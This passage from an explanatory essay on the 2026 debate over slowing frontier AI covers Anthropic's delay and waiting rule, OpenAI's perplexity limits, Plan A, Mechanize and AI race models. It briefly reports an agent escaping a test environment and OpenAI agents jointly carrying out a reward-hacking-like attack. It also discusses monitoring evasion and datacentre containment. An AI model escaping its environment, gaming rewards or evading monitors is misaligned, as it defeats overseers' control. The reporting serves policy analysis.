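Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after another agent escaped from a test environment, and Altman urged the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

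### What Anthropic did on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei moved from proposals to action, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

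Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said that even a short wait prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next. It also gives people time to study the new model first. He would like the law to impose a longer wait on every company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

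The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the measures into its model and estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*). Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because only pretraining is paused. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the later model will benefit from them.

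The waiting rule would delay progress more. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the group expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, the group expects delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

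Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because losing six weeks can erase a good part of a company's lead and still make almost no difference to when somebody builds a dangerous system.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the point where people can no longer stop it, waiting 14 days each time gains 84 days. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Häggström wants AI development to stop. The actual delay may be shorter than 84 days, because he assumed that nothing would advance during each wait, whereas Anthropic's rule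 bars only the newest model from the work.

One reader on LessWrong wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. Dearnaley added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to fake than a delay.

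### OpenAI's limits, and how to measure them

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

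Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, contrasts the two companies' concerns. Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are mainly concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes, because they think a mind vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if developers had aligned it perfectly. This is a considerable retreat from the early singularitarians' hope that a good enough superintelligence could safely become more intelligent without limit.

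But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) responded sarcastically to Altman's worry about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

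They did suggest perplexity as a yardstick. Pachocki had proposed it a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores, although he knew this would show competitors where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

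Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

One problem is that a limit on loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), sets out his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an overall capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

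Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat and lose almost nothing, by changing their training in a way that worsens the score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a model assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, the first Z in a test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones exist.

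The third drawback is the most serious for safety. If a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

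Bostrom's worry that progress might jump when a pause ends also applies to this kind of limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues take this seriously but still favour the proposal. They argue that a jump does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained before it, and that companies could avoid a jump by raising the limit gradually. They would also restrict research into better training methods.

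### Who would make the companies keep to it?

OpenAI says shared rules are necessary so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Axios's headline calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies would all be better off if they slowed down together, but each one gains by racing whatever the others do. In that case, a promise to slow down would achieve little without inspections and penalties. The leaders' own words suggest a less bleak situation, because if they really fear a catastrophe that would ruin them too, each should prefer to slow down as long as the others do. Reliable inspections might then be nearly enough. Which description fits depends on how much the leaders value safety over winning, which outsiders can't observe directly.

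In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that sincerity isn't enough. When Karpf wrote this in September, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. Anthropic already tests and audits its models in the ways it wants the law to require of everyone.

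Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf says bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He argues that evaluators who sit in Anthropic's offices, do similar work to its employees and earn a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's backers pay them just as well, he adds, they are hardly independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

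A proposal isn't bad just because it benefits Anthropic. Careful and cynical companies alike would want the law to require what they already do. They behave differently only when caution would put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. Anthropic's delay is a disadvantage of that kind. OpenAI says its September pause also came "at a real competitive cost".

Amodei had already complained in September that people accused Anthropic of hype, of "doomerism" and of trying to capture its regulators. In his November essay, he says he now wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators at every leading company, and that lets the government block the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. States could go further, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. The law would supply the enforcement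 that Karpf found missing, but it would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they go to work next.

Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little time. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this rather than arguing for it. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development, not one or two, before anyone could be confident of aligning a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

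## How do effective altruists and rationalists divide over the speed of AI?

Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research and Amodei calls a pause undesirable, but both expect AI to transform the world within years. They also both hope for a wonderful future, fear a catastrophe, and describe the problem in terms that rationalists and effective altruists developed over two decades.

People who share these ideas hold at least four positions on speed. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to slow it for many years under an international deal. Others join the leading companies to build superintelligence carefully. A few, most prominently Matthew Barnett, want to speed up its development.

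### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

When Holden Karnofsky was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He declined to recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Even if the institute built a superintelligence with goals it believed it had proved friendly, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". Karnofsky distrusted any complicated plan that nobody could test before the world's fate depended on it.

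Karnofsky thought the institute had also overlooked a safer design, a "tool" AI that would work out which action best served a purpose and show people its reasoning, whereas an "agent" would take the action itself. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. He expected advanced AI to come as tools, since nearly all software worked that way, and thought a good enough tool could help researchers solve the friendliness problem.

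Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and said the complaints were generally either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky still called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

Karnofsky's demand for testing has held up better than his forecast about tools. Companies started selling agents as soon as they could make them work. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain why in *The future of AI is already written*. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to win a race, but he thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory anyway. Anthropic doesn't fit that prediction, because it sells agents and also spends heavily on alignment.

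### Working from the inside

Karnofsky came to take the danger much more seriously. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. It mainly wanted a say in how the company handled safety, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, an eighth as much. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who was then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined them there in 2025.

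People who take this route don't necessarily fear AI less than those who stay outside. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) writes that something "fiendishly complex" is happening inside AI systems that people can't fully explain or predict, and he finds this "inherently very scary". He says his concern doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. Anthropic's reason for building them anyway is the "race to the top". Insiders can also study the newest models before anyone else. Critics reply that insiders lend skill and respectability to a race they can't control.

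OpenAI's board tested that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of an effective altruist charity. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

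Much of the press described the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman as a battle between altruists who wanted to slow AI down and accelerationists who didn't. Some facts fit that account. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, had said two months earlier that AI should advance at a small fraction of its current speed. Altman had also criticised Helen Toner, a board member, for a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

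But the directors didn't give speed as their reason. Shear said they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about safety procedures. Sutskever, who had no known ties to effective altruism, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

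The investigation isn't conclusive, since OpenAI's new leadership commissioned it and never released the full report. Still, the documents mostly describe a dispute about honesty and oversight. Directors who feared AI had more reason than most to care about oversight, so concern about safety probably played an indirect part.

The outcome is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a company from its boardroom. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power was useless once the staff and investors sided with him. The outcome is less discouraging for insiders who try to persuade their colleagues, because the employees turned out to have the power. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier".

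### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would stop

Karnofsky wanted experiments before anyone risked the world on a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can safely run the experiment that matters, which is testing safety methods on an AI strong enough to kill everyone and resist correction. They argue that developers can find and correct the faults of a weak AI, but that their methods must already work when an AI first becomes that powerful. They also think training gives AIs strange goals that developers can't predict, just as nobody could have predicted that humans would love ice cream from the fact that evolution selected them for having children.

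In their 2025 reply, Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain very little of what its brain eventually learns. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so they compare it to a child's upbringing. A child raised among people who all think it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

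They also doubt that AIs will go suddenly from weak to unstoppable. An AI could be like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If AIs spend years at that stage, people can notice problems and fix them, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Gradual progress helps only if AI systems' faults are visible. An AI that behaves well because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving may look the same as one with good goals. But Barnett and colleagues fairly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares can explain almost any good behaviour this way, so ordinary evidence hardly counts against their view.

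Barnett and his co-founders wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. The attack by OpenAI's agents eight months later was not such a plot. It resembled reward hacking, in which an AI pursues a high score instead of doing the task properly. The three founders had named reward hacking as one of the most plausible risks. People could also investigate the attack afterwards and make changes, as the founders would expect. But the agents had cooperated on a large scale without instructions, which makes it harder to treat such faults as small problems that developers can patch after release.

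### Plan A

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which recommends a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, its authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

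The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and by finding the huge data centres that house most of them. The group estimates that they could find 98.5%.
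3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. From the early 2030s they allow AI to improve up to a shared limit, which they raise at the same time in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the greatest human experts and set enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
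6. Around 2040, if they are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear launches. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence comes later.

The fifth step doesn't require trustworthy AIs. Guards would search everyone who entered or left the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour, and the outside connection would be too slow to smuggle out a model. Copying a 10-terabyte model at 10 kilobytes a second would take about 32 years. But the same link could carry fewer than 2,000 words a second, which is very little for a building full of AIs. The group doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan has people stop below that level.

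Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Treaties collapse. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country might also hide 1.5% of the chips from inspectors, though the group estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university laboratory might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

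Some readers of the announcement wanted a much longer halt, like what the group calls Plan S. One argued that humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the halt to raise human intelligence. Kokotajlo answered that smarter people might build superintelligence faster.

Another reader thought researchers would probably discover a learning method so efficient that controls on large data centres would no longer matter, and wanted to forbid researchers to share their discoveries. Plan A includes efforts to slow such discoveries, but it requires companies to be open about nearly everything except their models' weights. Kokotajlo thought secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He still called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Those who want to stop and those who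 want to go slowly therefore disagree more about how long a ban could last than about the danger.

The plan's weakest point is political. Kokotajlo admitted on Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that it assumes the American government follows the group's advice. He told Axios' *First look* that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down too.

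Supporters of Plan A think the world would still get the benefits of AI. Rodriguez and Cox say the economy would roughly double every year even with the slowdown. Alexander describes the choice as "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 vs. cancer cures in 2035". He accepts that if AI will produce only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and none of this matters much.

### Barnett and the founding of Mechanize

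Barnett's case for speed relies partly on the number of lives that earlier cures might save, but also on how he expects AI to develop. In 2024 posts collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with their own goals to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people, because both sides would gain.

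He also thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. People should therefore be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, and then use it to supervise a smarter one. Greenblatt, who later worked on Plan A, replied that researchers had tried using a chain of weaker models to supervise stronger ones. The method helped with chess puzzles, but not with training a model to judge a chatbot's answers.

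Barnett's third reason is moral. He thinks advanced AIs will probably be conscious and will have learned human ideas from human writing, so he would let them share control of the future, much as he would let children. He argues that total utilitarians should welcome a huge population of such minds. Kokotajlo replied that few effective altruists are such strict utilitarians. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accuses the Mechanize founders of seeing humanity's demise as "not a big deal". That is unfair to Barnett, who calls the death of everyone alive an absolute disaster.

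In April 2025 Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to found Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise doing people's jobs, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy.

The founders argue that this will happen whoever does it. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, and the Aztecs built cities on grids and levied taxes before they had met any Europeans. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such examples that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They grant that governments can delay a technology, and Plan A requires only a delay. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can also choose which technologies to develop first. Even if safety methods and superintelligence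 are both inevitable, whether the safety methods arrive five years before superintelligence or five years after could decide whether anyone survives.

### The quarrel over Mechanize

The launch caused an uproar, which Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W feared "another situation like Anthropic", where people with ties to effective altruism start a company that makes AI more capable instead of safer. A campaigner for a pause called Barnett a "sellout and traitor".

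Barnett answered that he still considered himself an effective altruist, since he used evidence and reason to improve the world. He complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the movement more strongly than its other values, although it depended on uncertain factual claims. He compared the attacks on him to cult behaviour, and later said the comparison had probably made the argument worse.

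Some of Barnett's critics thought the company's work was dangerous. Others thought the founders had broken trust, because Epoch had received money from funders who worried about AI risk. Barnett denied having used any money meant for slowing AI down. He said the new company had separate funding and wouldn't rely on his earlier work in any substantial way. A more careful critic pointed out that forecasting groups need staff who doubt the danger, as a check on everyone else's bias, but that funders and researchers will be less willing to support or confide in such people if they may leave to profit from what they learned.

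The charge of treason is weak, because Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for years. Some effective altruists who disagreed with him told him the insult was unreasonable. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed but said he too had grown more sceptical of AI risk and favoured faster development on balance. His colleagues held a range of views.

Some evidence goes against the idea of a sacred value. Barnett's long posts in favour of speed earned net scores of 75 and 134 on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, and his January 2026 essay scored 64. Readers may vote for a good argument without agreeing with it, so the scores show only that they tolerated his view. The effective altruists in the survey mentioned earlier generally rated AI risk as less promising than some other causes, which would be odd if slowing AI were what united the movement. However, someone can care more about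 malaria and still object strongly when people they know try to speed up AI.

After listening to the founders at length, Zvi concluded in *You Better Mechanize* that starting the company made sense given their beliefs. They thought AGI was fairly far off, expected its problems to be easy, and didn't mind some outcomes that he minds very much.

The table sets out the beliefs behind each camp's policy. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are hard to compare because people mean different things by "catastrophe". For example, Barnett gives about a 1% chance that all intelligent life on Earth will end this century, but that figure leaves out any future in which AIs survive and humans don't.

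| Camp | How likely is catastrophe? | Whose good counts? | What would extra time achieve? | Can rivals join a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon | People alive now and in the future | A chance to learn alignment properly, however long it takes | They must, because one builder is enough to kill everyone |
| Slow down for years (AI Futures Project) | High on the present course | People alive now and in the future | Years of alignment work by closely guarded AIs | Yes, if the United States and China can inspect each other |
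| Build carefully (Anthropic) | Serious, but very small with the right choices | Mainly people, now and later | A year or two could greatly reduce the risk | American rivals by law, authoritarian states as far as anyone can verify |
| Build up to agreed limits (OpenAI) | Serious enough to need limits | People, who must stay in control | Better safeguards before each new limit | Yes, through shared standards |
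| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Serious, especially where attack is easier than defence | People, with power spread widely | Stronger defences | Perhaps for a year or two, through controls on chips |
| Accelerate (Mechanize) | Very low | Living people first, but AIs count too | Little, because safety comes from use | They may delay AI but will not give it up |
| e/acc (Verdon) | A smaller worry than central control | Intelligence and civilisation in general | Little, and stagnation is itself a danger | No, and anyone able to enforce a deal would be dangerous |

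## What changes when rival states and party politics are taken into account?

Nobody decides the pace of AI for all of humanity, though most of the arguments so far treat it as humanity's choice. Bostrom looks for the launch date that is best for everyone alive, and Jezos describes civilisation almost as a single organism. In practice, governments will buy some AI systems and restrict others, and they may fight over them or try to seize them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry, and he returned it only after the Supreme Court ruled against him in June. A president who thought a company was about to build a decisive weapon would have a stronger motive than Truman did.

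In 2001 Yudkowsky could ignore rival states and party politics, because he promised the singularity to everyone in his Principle of Globalism and expected a superintelligence to take no interest in human ideologies. Today's company leaders want people to stay in control of AI, so it matters a great deal who has that control.

### Why sensible competitors take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model in which several teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

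A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

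*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1, two bitter enemies each choose *s* = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each would have an expected payoff of 0.5 if both took full precautions, and by racing they cut it to 0.25. Neither can fix this alone, because a team that takes more care mostly helps its enemy to win.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

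| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. A larger µ lowers it, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. (If skill counts for a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can even make the race safer. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.)

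When every team can see the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.1 and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions. A lead of 0.5 would allow a safety level of 0.5.

In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when competitors know where their rivals stand than when they don't. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, recently published scores that show rivals roughly how advanced their systems are. But the model leaves out agreements, and openness is most useful when it leads to one, because competitors can hardly agree on limits without knowing what the others have. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy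 gets in the way of trust.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow development and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. Neither has to be true. Customers don't want a system that deletes their files, so some safety work helps a company compete.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to gamble. Participants' general taste for risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for their position and the game's history. Governments may not behave like participants in a game, but if they do, keeping a rival far behind could make it more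 reckless.

### One company's restraint

Companies within one country face the same problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the model, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe if they race, but would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6% under a common rule that served their joint interests.

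Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not estimates of the real danger. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, the common rule would still lower it to about 4%. But in the model's 75% case, the rule would limit companies to putting 0.06% of their computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% in the race, and they would progress mainly because computers kept improving. A milder rule that cut the share to 10% at every company would still leave a 52% risk.

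A company that slows down alone achieves even less relative to what it gives up. If only one company adopted the 0.06% share, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a small step of this kind.

Gan finds one other way to slow companies to the coordinated pace, which is for all of them to publish every discovery immediately so that none can get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Immediate publication would also share their discoveries with foreign rivals, and fear of those rivals is the main political argument against slowing down.

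### The argument from China

According to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the Trump administration argues that the safety movement would make America fall behind China. This is a serious argument, because if a superintelligence obeys its owners, the state that gets it first could gain lasting military and economic dominance. China's government censors the press and imprisons dissidents, so people who care about political freedom have good reason to want it to come second. An American slowdown also wouldn't oblige China to slow down.

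*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, both score 0. If one pauses at 10 while the other reaches 12, the one that paused scores −2. Each country therefore has a reason to race, whatever the other does.

The same formula also supports a deal to pause, because if both sides pause at 10, both still score 0 and neither loses any security. The formula leaves out the chance that AI escapes everyone's control, and including it would make a shared pause better than a shared race. The difficulty is making sure both sides really pause.

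Those who want to slow down also use competition with China to support their own case. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses some of that time to be careful, and the American lead seems too short to allow much care. Leicht wrote in *Failing the Future* in April 2026 that widely available capabilities usually lag the most advanced ones by nine months. Chinese companies make many of the best freely available models, so this lag indicates how far behind they are, but only roughly, because companies in both countries can hold back their strongest systems. A lead can also disappear suddenly if spies steal a model's weights.

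A nine-month pause would reduce a 20% risk of catastrophe to about 12% if safety progressed at the rates Bostrom assumed for the period after AGI exists. That reduction is well worth having, but the pause would use up the United States' lead and leave most of the risk. Lifland would consider nine months far too short. The United States can try to lengthen its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, as it has since 2022, though few people expect this to add a decade.

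*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. The paper also warns that racing could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. If a country races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, but the risk of disaster is 40% whoever finishes. If it makes a deal, its chance of finishing first falls to 50% and the risk of disaster falls to 10%. An official who thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster should narrowly prefer the race, because it gives a 48% chance of finishing first without a disaster (0.6 × 0.8), compared with 45% under the deal (0.9 × 0.5). If a rival's success is only half as bad as a disaster, the deal is clearly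 better, scoring 0.675 to the race's 0.54 on a scale where the country's own success counts as 1, a rival's as 0.5 and a disaster as 0. Even when a deal would remove three-quarters of the danger, the choice can depend on how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with American dominance and with everyone dying.

### Would China agree, and could anyone check?

China has sought both to lead in AI and to cooperate with other countries on it. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These steps towards cooperation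 do not commit China to developing AI more slowly.

The Chinese professor Field and colleagues interviewed said people in China did not believe in an intelligence explosion. If China's leaders agree, they may not be racing towards superintelligence as hard as Washington fears. But they would also have less reason to sign a treaty to prevent such an explosion.

Inspectors could check some of the terms of a deal. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile factories. Large data centres are also hard to hide, which is why the AI Futures Project, in Plan A, expects governments to find nearly all existing AI chips.

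Finding the chips is easier than checking what they are used for. Gan points out that companies use the same chips to serve customers, to make models safer and to make them more capable. An inspector who counts chips cannot tell these uses apart. A treaty limiting the speed of AI development would need the monitoring equipment that Plan A calls for, which engineers have yet to develop. The parties would also have an incentive to cheat, because a secret advance is most valuable when everyone else has stopped advancing. A deal in late 2026 would therefore have to start with measures that are easier to check, such as registering chips and data centres, and add limits on speed later.

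### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026, after Amodei and others had called for a slower pace, the dispute moved into American party politics. On 14 September President Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the robots would not take over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said. He also compared fears of AI on social media with "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, Scribner reports.

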